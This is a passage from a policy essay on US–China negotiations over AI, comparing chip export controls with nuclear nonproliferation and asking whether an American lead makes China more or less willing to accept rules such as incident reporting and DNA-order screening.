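Chips are the closest match for uranium, and they are easier to control in one respect, because fewer companies are involved in making them. Each kind of equipment that the main nuclear export group restricts has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, according to Belfield, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Nearly all of those companies are in the United States or allied countries.

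But the nuclear powers had far more time. Almost 15 years passed between Eisenhower's speech and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a bomb from 1953 was still dangerous in 1968. Negotiators who took that long over AI would probably be writing rules for obsolete technology.

### Does a lead make a rival more willing to sign?

China's recent behavior lends some support to the case for bargaining from strength, since a country that wants relief from export controls has a reason to negotiate. Xi gave Trump an unusually warm welcome in Shenzhen two days after Washington tightened its rules on rented chips. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* quotes Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, as saying China needed "to stop this spiral of additional export controls".

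There is a Cold War precedent too. The Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defenses in 1972, after the United States had begun building its own system. Henry Kissinger, who helped negotiate the treaty, believed the American program had given Moscow a reason to bargain.

But the United States was willing to limit that program in return. In November 2026 Trump said he wanted to sell China only older chips and would accept selling it none. If China will face the same restrictions whether or not it signs an agreement, they give it no reason to sign.

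Pressure can also make a rival distrust an offer to negotiate. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the November rule. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators say Washington asked for talks because it feared losing its advantage. They may therefore see little need to make concessions. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, suggested in May that keeping chip disputes out of the AI talks might improve the atmosphere.

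A lead also affects the leader's willingness to agree to rules. In 1946 the United States did not want to give up its bombs until everyone else had accepted controls. Bessent now calls the American lead the best defense against dangerous Chinese models, and an official who believes that will be reluctant to trade any of it away. In the race model, the leader needs its lead in order to be careful, but in negotiations over rules the same lead can make it think no agreement is necessary.

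The effect of an American lead probably depends on the rule. As Salib argues, China is unlikely to accept a deal that keeps it permanently behind, and a larger American lead would make a limit on training look worse to China. A lead could help with an exchange, such as more chips for Chinese companies that accept audits, because the United States would be offering something China can't easily make. But that would require Washington to loosen controls it has just tightened, and more chips would help China catch up.

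The size of the US lead should matter least for rules against misuse by criminals and terrorists, so the United States doesn't need to extend its lead before proposing them. In Miami, it could offer to report serious incidents within two days, screen DNA orders and accept test orders from China, and it could ask China to do the same. Persuading China to stop publishing its most capable hacking models would be much harder, and the United States would probably have to give something in return.
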